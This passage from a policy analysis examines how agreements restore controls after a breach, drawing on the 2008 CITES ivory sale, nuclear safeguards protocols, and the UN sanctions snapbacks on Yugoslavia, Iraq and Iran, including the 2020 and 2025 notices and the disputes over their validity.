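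Supporters of the sale had expected the opposite, because customers who could buy legal ivory would no longer need smugglers. Hsiang and Sekar argue that two other effects can outweigh this one. Legal ivory may make buying ivory more respectable, and it makes smuggled ivory easier to pass off as legal. China required a photo card for each legal carving larger than a trinket, but a journalist they quote reported that dealers kept the cards after a sale and reused them for carvings from smuggled tusks.

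Their design assumes that nothing else suddenly changed the ivory trade in 2008, which was also the year of the global financial crisis. They found no similar jump in the poaching of other species or in Chinese purchases of gold and jewellery, which makes a general rush into valuables less likely. However, their data are yearly, so an elephant poached in January 2008 counts as a death after the July announcement. They asked CITES for monthly figures, but its agreements with the elephant states prevented it from sharing them. With only two or three years of data on each side of the announcement, the estimated jump is about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

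The technical advisory group for MIKE and ETIS rejected the study in a paper for the 2016 conference. In its own analysis, the group found that poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, with no sudden increase in 2008. The group added that illegal ivory trade had started to increase in about 2007, before the sale.

The economists Quy-Toan Do, Andrei Levchenko and Lin Ma raised a different objection on a World Bank blog: Hsiang and Sekar's main analysis counts a site with two carcasses as much as one with a hundred. At a site with two carcasses, a single poached elephant moves PIKE from 0 to 0.5. Of the 77 sites, 24 recorded fewer than three carcasses a year on average, while seven recorded more than 50 and accounted for 51.5 per cent of all the poached elephants. When the statistician Fiona Underwood gave more weight to observations with more carcasses, the jump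 disappeared.

Hsiang and Sekar replied to the advisory group in *Evidence should be used in global management of endangered species*, and in 2019 they published a revised study that tested the objection about small sites. They weighted each site by its average number of carcasses over the whole period and got a jump of 0.128, almost the same as the original. They also traced the 2009 dip in the overall totals largely to a drought at two Kenyan sites, where so many elephants died naturally that PIKE fell. Their answer on small sites is fairly strong, but it does not settle the matter, because the weighting substantially changed their estimate of the trend before 2008, which is what the advisory group was arguing about.

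A later paper by some of the critics, *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2018), estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the price of ivory increases the illegal supply by only about 4 per cent. For the sale to have increased poaching by 66 per cent through demand alone, the price would have had to rise to about three and a half times its old level. Either the price rose that steeply, or the sale also made smuggling easier, or something else caused part of the increase.

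Both sides agree that poaching rose greatly in these years. There is respectable evidence that the sale contributed, but it rests on a single event with no unaffected ivory market to compare against, and more analysis of the same data is unlikely to change that. Campaigners are often less cautious. The Revelator's *Southern Africa's ivory delusion* (2026) states flatly that the sales led to more poaching.

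### Who has to prove what

The annotation for the 2008 sale allowed the Standing Committee to stop the trade if a country broke the rules or if there were "proven detrimental impacts" on other elephant populations. The second test requires proof both that harm has risen and that the trade caused it, so any doubt favours the trade. Nobody could have met this test in time. Hsiang and Sekar published their study seven years after the ivory reached Asia, and specialists disputed it at once.

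The rules for the 1999 sale were a little softer. Under CITES's *Operational procedure regarding implementation of paragraph g) of Decision 10.1, Part A* (1999), the Secretariat was to look into reports of an important increase in poaching and any link to the sale. If it saw reason for concern, it would take a precautionary approach to its recommendations. But it could recommend a halt because of increased poaching only if it concluded that the increase was "owing to" the trade, whereas for a breach of the conditions on controls it needed only to establish the breach. The treaty's newsletter, CITES's *World* (1999), described the mechanism as covering "evidence of increased poaching", which is a much easier test to meet because it leaves out the cause.

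CITES puts the burden the other way round when its parties decide whether to downgrade a species in the first place. Annex 4 of Resolution Conf. 9.24 sets out precautionary measures for that decision. If the parties are uncertain about the state of a species or the effect of trade on it, they must act in the best interest of its conservation and choose measures in proportion to the risk. A species can move from Appendix I to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the biological criteria for Appendix I and one of these safeguards applies:

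- Traders do not want the species, and the move is unlikely to stimulate trade in other Appendix I species or make the rules on them harder to enforce.
- Traders probably do want it, but the conference is satisfied with how the countries where it lives manage it and enforce the treaty.
- The proposal includes an export quota or another special measure, and effective enforcement is in place.

A species also cannot go straight from Appendix I to no listing. It must first stay in Appendix II for at least two intervals between conferences while the parties monitor the effects of trade.

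For elephants, a panel of up to six experts also reviews each proposed downgrade under CITES's *Consideration of proposals for the transfer of African elephant populations*. The panel considers whether the population is viable, whether anti-poaching work is effective and whether smugglers move ivory from other countries through the exporter's territory. The exporting country should give the panel unrestricted access to its data. Opponents of a downgrade can use such tests without proving that trade would do harm. When Zambia sought a downgrade in 2019, Conservation Action Trust's *Elephants and Ivory CITES CoP18 Report* argued that the country's elephants still met the precautionary criteria for Appendix I because their number had fallen from 200,000 in 1972 to between 17,000 and 26,000 in 2015.

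Once the other parties agree to a downgrade, the burden of convincing them therefore moves from the exporter to its critics. One argument for this is that poaching can rise because of a war or a new smuggling route far from the exporter, and a rule that stopped legal trade after any increase would punish countries that had done nothing wrong. IWMC also accused campaigners of blaming the 1997 decision for unverified cases of poaching before anyone had sold any ivory. But moving the burden gives the least protection when harm is real and its cause is hard to trace.

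The parties could have avoided part of the dispute by agreeing on a test before the 2008 sale. They could have named the sites, the weights, the years for comparison and the size of increase that would count. A fixed test cannot identify the cause of an increase, but the parties could decide beforehand who has to explain it. For example, trade might pause when PIKE passed the threshold and resume if the exporter showed that something other than the trade had caused the increase. In March 2013, more than four years after the auctions, a document for the CITES conference still listed whether legal trade encourages illegal trade as a question that "might be explored".

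### How often an alarm is wrong

Even if nobody has to prove the cause, the indicator itself can be wrong. Suppose a treaty's members think a country has a 10 per cent chance of breaching its conditions in any year. Their indicator raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the years with a breach and in 10 per cent of the years without one.

Suppose a condition is breached in 10 years out of every 100 on average, and an indicator goes off in 8 of those 10 years and in 9 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 17 alarms, or 47 per cent, are real. The indicator is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because years without a breach are much more common. The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect test, including tests of the safeguards on AI models.

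The members might use two indicators and act only when both go off. If the indicators' errors are independent, both detect a breach 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, and both give a false alarm 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. The chance that a double alarm is real is then (0.1 × 0.64) ÷ (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 88 per cent. But the members now miss 36 per cent of breaches instead of 20. If they instead acted when either indicator went off, they would miss fewer breaches but get more false alarms.

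| Rule for acting | Breaches caught | False alarms in years without a breach | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Both of two indicators | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Either of two indicators | 96% | 19% | 36% |

Two indicators are seldom independent. If a war in one region leads to more poaching and more seizures, MIKE and ETIS will both show an increase, even if the exporter is keeping all its promises. If the second indicator gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, rather than in a tenth, the chance that a double alarm is real drops from 88 per cent to 59 per cent. A check on results is better paired with a check on controls, because a war elsewhere does not create discrepancies in Namibia's ivory stock records.

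How likely members should think it is that an alarm is real also depends on how much they trusted the country beforehand. If they put the yearly chance of a breach at 30 per cent rather than 10, they should put the chance that a single alarm is real at 77 per cent. Members who disagree about a country's honesty can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm.

The right rule depends on which mistake does more harm. Where a missed breach does slow damage, the members can wait for two alarms. If a breach continues and each year's readings are independent, the chance of missing it falls from 36 per cent in the first year to 13 per cent over two. Where the damage is quick or permanent, they may prefer to act on one alarm and accept that they will often be wrong. They can limit the harm from false alarms by responding to the first alarm with an inspection instead of closing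 the trade. In the example, inspectors would make 17 visits in a century, and the exporter would keep its market after the nine that found nothing wrong.

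## Who can declare a breach, and what happens if nobody agrees

After an alarm, controls return only if someone with the authority to act declares a breach. Agreements differ in how many people must support that declaration. If one person is enough, the control can return within days, but one mistaken or hostile person can also end relief that should continue. If most members must agree, mistakes are rarer, but a country in breach can block the declaration if enough members side with it. The table is ordered from the least agreement required to the most.

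| What starts the return | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Nobody | Nuclear inspections in countries with very little nuclear material |
| A monitor's report | One official | UN sanctions on Yugoslavia in the 1990s |
| A party's notice | One government | UN sanctions on Iran after 2015 |
| A committee's decision | Most of a committee | A halt to trade under CITES |
| A vote of the parties | Two-thirds of those voting | A return to Appendix I under CITES |

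### When a fact is enough

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material to the IAEA and admit its inspectors. Countries with very little nuclear material can get a Small Quantities Protocol, an add-on agreement that suspends most of the detailed duties. Under the model text in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the suspension lasts "until such time as" the country holds more material than the set limits or decides to build a nuclear facility. According to the Arms Control Association, the limit is one kilogram for plutonium, with higher limits for uranium.

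Nobody has to complain or vote for the suspended duties to take effect. If a cabinet approves a research reactor on 1 March, the duties apply from that day, even if the IAEA first hears of the reactor in June.

The country itself is the first to know, though, and may be the only one. It must tell the agency before it exceeds the limits and as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, but a government that wanted to hide a reactor would not report it. The original protocol of 1974 made this problem worse. It suspended inspections and the country's first report on its nuclear material, so the IAEA could not verify that a country qualified for the protocol, as VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, points out. A country also did not have to announce a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived there, according to *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments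 of States in the Middle East* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, so it might already have built most of the plant by then.

In 2005 the IAEA's board called the protocol a weakness in the inspection system and approved a new text. Countries that adopt the new text must report what nuclear material they hold and accept inspections. In its report on 2024, the IAEA counted 15 countries still on the old text, and it no longer draws conclusions about their nuclear material.

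Governments can also agree to end the protocol before a triggering fact occurs. Saudi Arabia did so through letters that took effect on 31 December 2024, as the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records. Agreeing on a date in writing avoids an argument about when a government "decided" to build something. The best triggers are facts that inspectors can measure, such as a quantity in kilograms, under loosened controls that keep those inspectors in place.

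### When one official can report a breach

Many conditions are too complicated to check by counting. During the Bosnian war the Security Council wanted Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, to keep its border with Bosnia closed to everything except food, medical supplies and clothing. In return, *Resolution 943 (1994)* suspended a small part of the sanctions on Yugoslavia. Passenger flights could use Belgrade airport, a ferry could run to Italy, and Yugoslav teams could compete abroad.

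The suspension lasted 100 days at first and began only after international monitors had certified that the border was closed. The UN Secretary-General then reported to the Council every thirty days. If he reported that Yugoslavia was not keeping the border closed, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day, "unless the Security Council decides to the contrary". Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so one of them alone could ensure that the sanctions returned. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, part of a guide to Council procedure, call the voting rule in the Iran resolution unique. Its compulsory vote was unusual, but the Council had already adopted a reverse veto, which lets a permanent member block continued relief but not the return of sanctions,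 in the Yugoslav case 21 years earlier.

The Council could also end the relief under Resolution 943 by not renewing it. In September 1995, it was still considering the border monitors' reports when seven governments proposed a new draft resolution (UN Security Council, 1995).

Two months later the leaders of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia initialled a peace agreement in Dayton, Ohio. The next day, the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1022 (1995)* suspended most of the sanctions indefinitely. Either the High Representative, a civilian official whose post the agreement created, or the commander of the international force could now trigger the sanctions' return by telling the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serbs were "failing significantly to meet their obligations". The sanctions would then resume on the fifth day unless the Council decided otherwise. The commander had to report through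 "the appropriate political authorities", which gave governments a chance to delay or soften the message.

Resolution 1022 also contained a stricter trigger. If Yugoslavia failed to sign the final agreement on the appointed day while the others were ready to sign, the sanctions would return on the fifth day after the Secretary-General reported the failure. For this trigger, the drafters could leave out the words that let the Council decide otherwise, because anyone can see whether a government has signed a document, whereas deciding whether it is "failing significantly" requires judgement.

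The Council used a monitor's report less successfully in Iraq. It adopted Resolution 1284 in December 1999 by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). The Council intended to suspend the economic sanctions for 120 days at a time once both the IAEA and a new inspection commission had reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days. An adverse report from the head of either body would end the suspension.

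Iraq therefore needed two favourable reports and a further Council decision to gain relief, and could lose it through one unfavourable report. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Council had not defined "cooperated in all respects". Under that wording, one locked door might have counted as a failure to cooperate. France called the criteria ambiguous. China argued that a good report should suspend the sanctions automatically, and asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of relief. Iraq did not admit the new commission's inspectors until November 2002, and the American-led invasion followed four months later. The Council never suspended the sanctions under this clause.

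An official who has seen the evidence and has nothing to gain from the trade is usually a better judge than a rival government. But officials can find it harder to report honestly when their reports can restore sanctions. A border monitor may soften a report if an adverse finding would ground flights from Belgrade in five working days. The accused country and its friends also have more reason to attack the monitor. In 1999 China told the Council that Iraq's previous inspectors had misled it, and demanded that the Council have "absolute control" over the new ones. With that much control, Council members could fight over the monitor's wording instead of over the sanctions.

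### When a committee has to agree

CITES leaves the decision to its Standing Committee, which is made up of governments. The committee can itself halt the permitted elephant trade, but for most other downgrades with limits it can only call on the parties to act.

Only the parties can put a species back in Appendix I, because Article XV of the treaty lets no one else amend the appendices. They can decide at a conference or by post. For a postal decision, they have 60 days to comment on a proposal and then 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the species moves without a vote, and the change takes effect 90 days later. If any party objects, the proposal goes to a postal vote. At least half the parties, or 93 of the present 185, must then reply within 60 days, and two-thirds of those voting for or against must support the move. If too few reply, the proposal goes to the next conference.

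So a return to Appendix I needs a new vote if any party objects, and the exporting country has an obvious reason to. Even without an objection, the waiting periods add up to six months.

For elephants, the committee's power to halt trade makes up for much of this. If it stopped exports of hides from Botswana, exporters could not sell them commercially, just as if the elephants were back in Appendix I. The halt is also easier to lift, since the committee can end it without asking the conference. Exporters will probably see that as fair protection against mistakes, but opponents of the trade may object that the committee can reopen it without winning their votes.

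### When one government's notice is enough

Resolution 2231 set different triggers for lifting and restoring sanctions on Iran. An IAEA report ended the sanctions, but only a complaint from a participating government could bring them back. The agency had to tell the Council if it found reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's commitments, but this had no automatic effect. Inspectors were therefore spared the pressure of knowing that their findings could trigger sanctions, but the decision to start that process was left to governments with interests of their own.

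Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution set out the procedure. The table lists each step alongside what happened in 2025, as described in *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, a group that tracks the Council's work.

| Time | What the resolution requires | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | A participating state notifies the Council | France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August |
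| By day 10 | Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to continue the relief | No member submitted one |
| After day 10 | The Council's president must submit a draft if nobody else has | South Korea, the president that month, introduced one on 8 September |
| By day 30 | The Council must vote | It voted on 19 September |
| Any time before the end of day 30 | The complaining state can stop the process by reporting that the issue is resolved | Talks continued, but the three governments did not stop it |
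| Midnight GMT after day 30 | The old resolutions apply again unless the Council has voted to continue the relief | The three governments regard the sanctions as back from 28 September |

Some American sources give the date as 27 September because it was still eight in the evening in New York.

The old sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution to continue the relief, whether because a permanent member vetoes the draft, too few members support it, or the Council never votes. A Council president who favors the relief therefore cannot preserve it by leaving the vote off the agenda.

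### How the reverse veto changes the result

A Council resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against. The same rule applied to the Iran sanctions, but the drafters had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted rather than whether to reimpose them. The table's two columns compare these questions, assuming the members hold the same opinions in both.

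| What the 15 members want | Ordinary question: restore the sanctions? | Resolution 2231: continue the relief? |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent member wants sanctions, 14 members want relief | 1 vote for, so relief continues | 14 votes for but a veto, so sanctions return |
| 13 members want sanctions, two permanent members want relief | 13 votes for but a veto, so relief continues | 2 votes for, so sanctions return |
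| Eight members want relief, seven abstain | No votes for, so relief continues | 8 votes for, one too few, so sanctions return |
| Ten members want relief, five elected members want sanctions | 5 votes for, so relief continues | 10 votes for and no veto, so relief continues |

In the third row, nobody has asked for sanctions, but they return because seven members abstain. Sievers and Daws point out that this gave the elected members more influence than most commentators noticed.

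The last row matters for Germany, which could give notice as a participant in the deal but has no veto and often no seat on the Council. If Germany had complained alone, and the permanent members and four others had voted to continue the relief, its notice would have failed. Only a participant with a veto could be sure of restoring the sanctions.

When any one of several governments can complain, a real breach is unlikely to be missed, but a false complaint is more likely. Suppose each of the six governments that made the deal with Iran has a 10 per cent chance of complaining in a year when Iran is complying, perhaps because of bad intelligence or an election. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. If at least four had to agree, the chance of a false complaint would be about 0.1 per cent. If each government is 60 per cent likely to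 complain in a year with a real breach, the chance that at least one does is 99.6 per cent, but the chance that at least four do is only 54 per cent. Allies consult one another, so the real difference between the two rules is smaller, but in the same direction.

### The dispute procedure inside the deal

The negotiators tried to filter out hasty complaints with a separate procedure in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, which the UN Security Council annexed to *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. A participant first takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, where all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve the issue. Any participant can then refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days.

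Either side in the dispute can also ask for a three-member Advisory Board, with one member from each side and one independent member. The board has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the commission then has up to 5 days to consider it. If the complaining government is still not satisfied and considers the issue significant non-performance, it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both.

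The four periods add up to 50 days, but the ministers and the board can work at the same time, so the whole procedure takes 35. The Council's 30 days would bring the time from complaint to restored sanctions to 65 days. The ministers and the commission can extend their 15 days only by consensus, so the accused government cannot delay the procedure on its own. It also cannot win the case, because the procedure ends when the complaining government is satisfied and nobody involved can reject a complaint as unfounded.

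Iran could use the procedure too, and did so against the Europeans in July 2020, but its position was weaker if the dispute went on to the Council. Resolution 2231 lets any participating state, including Iran, notify the Council of another's non-performance. If Iran had complained to the Council that the Europeans were breaking the deal, and the Council had not voted to continue the relief, UN sanctions on Iran would have returned, so Iran's only useful threat was to stop performing its own commitments.

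### The American notice of 2020

The United States was the first government to use snapback, although it had already left the Iran nuclear deal. In August 2020 it wanted to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was about to expire, but its draft resolution won only one other vote, from the Dominican Republic. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments.

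*Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020), which the US ambassador to the UN sent the day after the notice, sets out the American legal case. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the "JCPOA participants", including the United States. Paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" complain. The word "State" excludes the European Union, which is also on the list, so the drafters had evidently thought about whom to leave out, yet they did not add "currently participating". The letter argued that only the Council can change its own resolutions, so a president's decision to leave a separate, non-binding political deal could not remove a country from the list.

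The other governments in the deal answered that the United States had given up the right when it left. "Participant" ordinarily means someone who takes part, and the United States no longer attended the Joint Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) found the text unclear. "Participant" could mean the governments that were participants in July 2015 or only those still performing their commitments, and the deal has no clause on withdrawal.

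The American reading fits the wording of the list quite well but fits the purpose of the resolution much less well, because it would let a government abandon a bargain and still punish another party for breaking it. It would also make the dispute procedure pointless for that government, which no longer had a seat on the commission where the procedure begins.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American claim in writing, according to the International Crisis Group analysis *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN* (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020). American diplomats asked Indonesia and then Niger, which held the presidency in August and September respectively, to put forward the draft on continuing relief so that the United States could veto it. Both refused. No court settled the dispute. Gowan and colleagues note that nobody in the UN system could rule on it, except perhaps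 the International Court of Justice, and that the Council showed little sign of asking the court to do so.

On 19 September, thirty days after the notice, Pompeo declared that the sanctions were back. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wrote that he would not act because of the uncertainty, and almost every other government carried on as before. In February 2021 a new American administration withdrew the claim.

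The United States appeared to have met the requirements of paragraph 11. It had given notice, thirty days had passed, and the Council had adopted no resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions stayed lifted because the other members refused to treat Pompeo's letter as a notice. The drafters had protected the return of sanctions from a veto, but they had not said who decides whether the process has begun.

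### The European notice of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal, so the objection that the United States had left it did not apply to them. In their letter of 28 August 2025 they said that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. Several hundred kilograms of it were enriched to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent, and inspectors could no longer account for them. Iran said it had exceeded the limits in response to the American withdrawal.

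The three governments also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October. Under the resolution, a hostile president cannot prevent the return of sanctions, but the events of 2020 had shown that a president could create considerable doubt by declining to act on a notice.

On 19 September the Council voted on South Korea's draft to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. The reverse veto still decided the outcome, because if the same nine opponents had proposed new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have blocked them.

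A week later Russia and China asked the Council to extend the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026, but again only four members voted in favour.

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the notice was void. If it was, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good. If the notice was valid and restored the sanctions, then under paragraph 9 of the resolution the expiry clause no longer applies. A government therefore cannot hold that the sanctions returned for three weeks and then lapsed.

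### The objections to the European notice

Iran, Russia and China made three main arguments. Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, examines each in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

They argued first that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a notice to the Council should describe the complaining government's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust that procedure. In a statement reprinted in *The Iran Snapback Mechanism* (Berendsen, 2025), a paper for US Central Command, the three European governments replied that they had opened the procedure on 14 January 2020. They also pointed to the negotiations of 2021 and 2022, and to their offer in July 2025 to extend the resolution if Iran resumed talks and gave inspectors access.

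The Europeans had opened the procedure, but nobody finished it. In late January 2020 the participants extended the commission's 15 days without setting a new deadline. Sedehi reports that the commission never met on the complaint and that none of the later steps followed. By 28 August 2025 it was too late to start again, because the full 65 days would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. The Europeans would have had to start by about 13 August to finish in time.

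Whether the Europeans had to follow the deal's dispute procedure before giving notice depends on how the resolution and the deal fit together. Paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only a notice, and paragraph 10 "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures. On one reading, the European notice was therefore valid even if they had skipped every step. On another, paragraph 11 includes the conditions in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal, because the Council annexed the deal to its resolution. The Europeans would then have to show good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, which is a lower standard than exhausting it. Five years of talks could meet that standard, although the deal's timetable suggests that the drafters intended a more orderly process. Berendsen thought the notice was justified only if a European letter of 8 August 2025 counted as such an effort, which seems too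 narrow given the earlier negotiations.

The Europeans' position was also awkward because they had earlier told Iran that it could not reduce its commitments in response to the American withdrawal without first exhausting the dispute procedure. Their best defence in 2025, that the resolution stands apart from the deal, was also the argument the United States had made in 2020. A government can use that argument to defend giving notice without the dispute steps and still say that a country that has left the deal is not a participant. But it has to explain why the deal determines who is a participant and not whether the dispute steps are required.

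Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, made the charge of bad faith. Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to resume cooperation, and he told the Council that he had also reached an understanding with the French foreign minister, but that American pressure had undone it. The Europeans had asked for access to nuclear sites, an account of the highly enriched uranium and new talks with the United States. It was reasonable to refuse the Cairo agreement because it set no deadlines and nobody could have verified its results before the thirty days ran out. In any case, paragraph 13 asks the parties to "strive to resolve the issue" but does not oblige a complaining government to accept an offer. Only the complaining government could report the issue resolved, and if it did not, the sanctions relief would end unless the Council voted to keep it.

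The third objection was that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. The three governments argued that the Europeans had promised to help Iran trade and raise finance, but had instead complied with American sanctions and kept some of their own. Araghchi wrote in July 2025 that the Europeans had lost their status as participants by doing so. The joint letter quoted a 1970s opinion of the International Court of Justice, under which a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them.

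Under the clean hands doctrine, a claimant's own misconduct can bar its claim. The court has repeatedly refused to dismiss a claim at the outset on this ground, though it has left open whether the argument could succeed later in a case. Sedehi suggests that the three governments would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith, since the participants had committed to carrying out the deal in good faith. The Europeans answered that they had remained committed to the deal after the American withdrawal and tried for years to save it.

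Paragraph 11 does not require a complaining government to have kept its own promises. If it did, snapback would be unavailable whenever both sides had fallen short, which is how deals usually fail. Without such a rule, however, a government can withhold what it promised, wait for the other side to respond in kind, and then call the response a breach. The resolution has no test for distinguishing this tactic from a case where both sides simply fell short. Non-performance by Iran was also easier to prove because inspectors could weigh its uranium, while Europe's trade promises were much vaguer and set no agreed number of bank transfers below which Europe would have failed.

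The Europeans have the better case on the text. They were still in the deal, and paragraph 11 contains none of the conditions their opponents read into it. The strongest objection is the skipped steps, because the deal calls for an effort to exhaust them and the Europeans once insisted on that effort themselves.

### What the drafters left open

The drafters could have closed two of these gaps with one sentence each. The first could have said that a government stays a participant until it announces its withdrawal, which would have ruled out both the American notice and Araghchi's argument about the Europeans. The second could have said whether a notice is valid before the dispute procedure is complete. They might also have added that a procedure that starts and then stalls counts as complete after 35 days, even if nobody convened a meeting.

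Even clear wording would not have settled who applies it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Council has no independent way to judge such claims and that its members usually settle them politically. In 2020 the Secretary-General did not take a side. After September 2025 the UN Iran sanctions committee's website listed the sanctions as restored, and Russia protested that UN staff had no right to take sides.

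One remedy is a quick vote on the notice. Under the UN Charter, procedural decisions need nine votes and no member can veto them. The resolution could have made the validity of a notice a procedural matter, so that each notice stood unless nine members rejected it within, say, a week. Thirteen members opposed the American notice in writing, so it would probably have failed. The European notice would probably have stood, since only four members voted to continue the relief.

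But that vote would weaken the guarantee that persuaded governments to lift the sanctions. Nine members could dismiss a well-founded complaint on a pretext, and no permanent member could stop them. The drafters could reduce this danger by confining the vote to whether the complaining state is still a participant and whether 35 days have passed since it first raised the dispute. Anyone can check both facts, so dishonest votes would at least be visible.

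## What comes back after a breach

Once someone has declared a breach, the text of the old rules can return in a day, but it has little effect without bodies to apply the rules and governments willing to follow them. Suppose the members of the solvent treaty closed the office that policed List A exports when they moved the solvent to List B. Sixty days after a breach, the solvent would be back on List A, but nobody would be checking shipments, and exporters could keep selling as before.

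The old UN sanctions resolutions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, but the committee and panel that should have overseen them never started work. There is little independent evidence of who has complied.

### The rules that returned

Reversion restored six Security Council resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010, which Sedehi lists as 1696, 1737, 1747, 1803, 1835 and 1929. Three of them contain most of the sanctions. Resolution 1737 requires Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and freezes the assets of people and companies involved in its nuclear programme. Resolution 1747 bars Iran from exporting arms. Resolution 1929 bars other countries from selling Iran heavy weapons such as tanks and attack helicopters, and bars Iran from work on ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead.

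The restored Resolution 1737 bars Iran from enriching uranium at all, while the 2015 deal allowed enrichment up to 3.67 per cent. Iran would therefore still be in breach if it returned to the 2015 limits. Now that the thirty days after the European notice have passed, only a new Security Council resolution can lift the sanctions, and any permanent member can veto it.

The restored rules were also out of date. Resolution 1747 names Qasem Soleimani, a general the United States killed in 2020. In April 2026 the United States asked to update entries on the sanctions list, but China and Russia apparently opposed the request, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

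China, Russia and Iran still deny that the rules are in force. The UN Secretariat considers them in force and has put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In June 2026, France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on all countries to implement the rules fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Most of the UN's 193 members do not sit on the Security Council and have had no vote that would show their view.

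Companies must obey the law of their own country, so governments also had to restore the sanctions in national law. On 29 September 2025 the European Union reinstated the UN measures and its own broader sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian crude oil. It could act quickly partly because it had kept its main Iran regulation in force throughout the sanctions relief and only had to amend it. The United Kingdom added dozens of people and organisations to its sanctions list the same day.

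### Contracts signed during the relief

Reversion is hard on companies that did lawful business while the sanctions were lifted. Paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 gives them some protection. The restored resolutions do not apply "with retroactive effect" to contracts signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, provided carrying out the contract is consistent with the nuclear deal, Resolution 2231 and the older resolutions.

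That proviso removes much of the protection. Suppose a country agreed in 2022, after the UN arms embargo had lapsed, to sell Iran twenty attack helicopters, and had delivered twelve by the day the sanctions returned. Nobody should be able to punish the seller for those twelve. But delivering the other eight would be inconsistent with Resolution 1929, so the contract gives the seller no right to send them. Read literally, the proviso makes paragraph 14 almost redundant, since a contract that is consistent with the older resolutions would not break them anyway. The most sensible reading is that the paragraph protects what companies did during the relief, not what they deliver afterwards. The US Treasury took the same position on American sanctions in 2016, when it told companies that it would not punish them for lawful business during the relief but that a return of sanctions would apply to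 later transactions.

If the drafters had protected every contract in full, Iran could have signed twenty-year deals during sanctions relief and kept most of the benefit after a breach. But with no protection, fewer companies would have invested, and Iran would have had less reason to keep its commitments. The drafters chose wording closer to no protection, and companies could not be sure how much it protected.

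A short period for winding up business is a reasonable compromise. The European Union let companies carry out some existing oil and gas contracts until 1 January 2026, three months after its sanctions returned. Paragraph 14 protects contracts signed before the sanctions return, so a company could still sign a protected contract in the thirty days after the European notice. The drafters could have prevented a last-minute rush by using the date of the notice instead, much as CITES parties did with their 2007 cutoff date for ivory.

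### Why the committee and the panel could not work

The Security Council oversees the Iran sanctions through the 1737 Committee, which is named after the resolution that created it and includes all fifteen Council members. The committee decides which people and companies to sanction, considers requests for exemptions and reviews reports on how countries apply the sanctions. A panel of experts, which the Council created in Resolution 1929, was meant to gather evidence for the committee. Both bodies ceased to exist while the sanctions were lifted, and the return of the sanctions revived them on paper.

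The committee works by consensus. Its chair proposes a decision, which takes effect unless a member objects within ten days. Sedehi points out that even a meeting's agenda needs everyone's agreement. China and Russia could therefore stop all the committee's work without using a veto in the Council.

The reverse veto did not help, because it covered only the vote on whether to continue the relief. For every later decision, nothing happened unless the Council or the committee agreed to act.

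| Decision | What it needs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the relief from sanctions | Nine votes and no veto, or the sanctions return | The vote failed in September 2025 and the sanctions returned |
| Hold a Council meeting on the committee's work | Nine votes, with no veto allowed | Passed in March and June 2026 |
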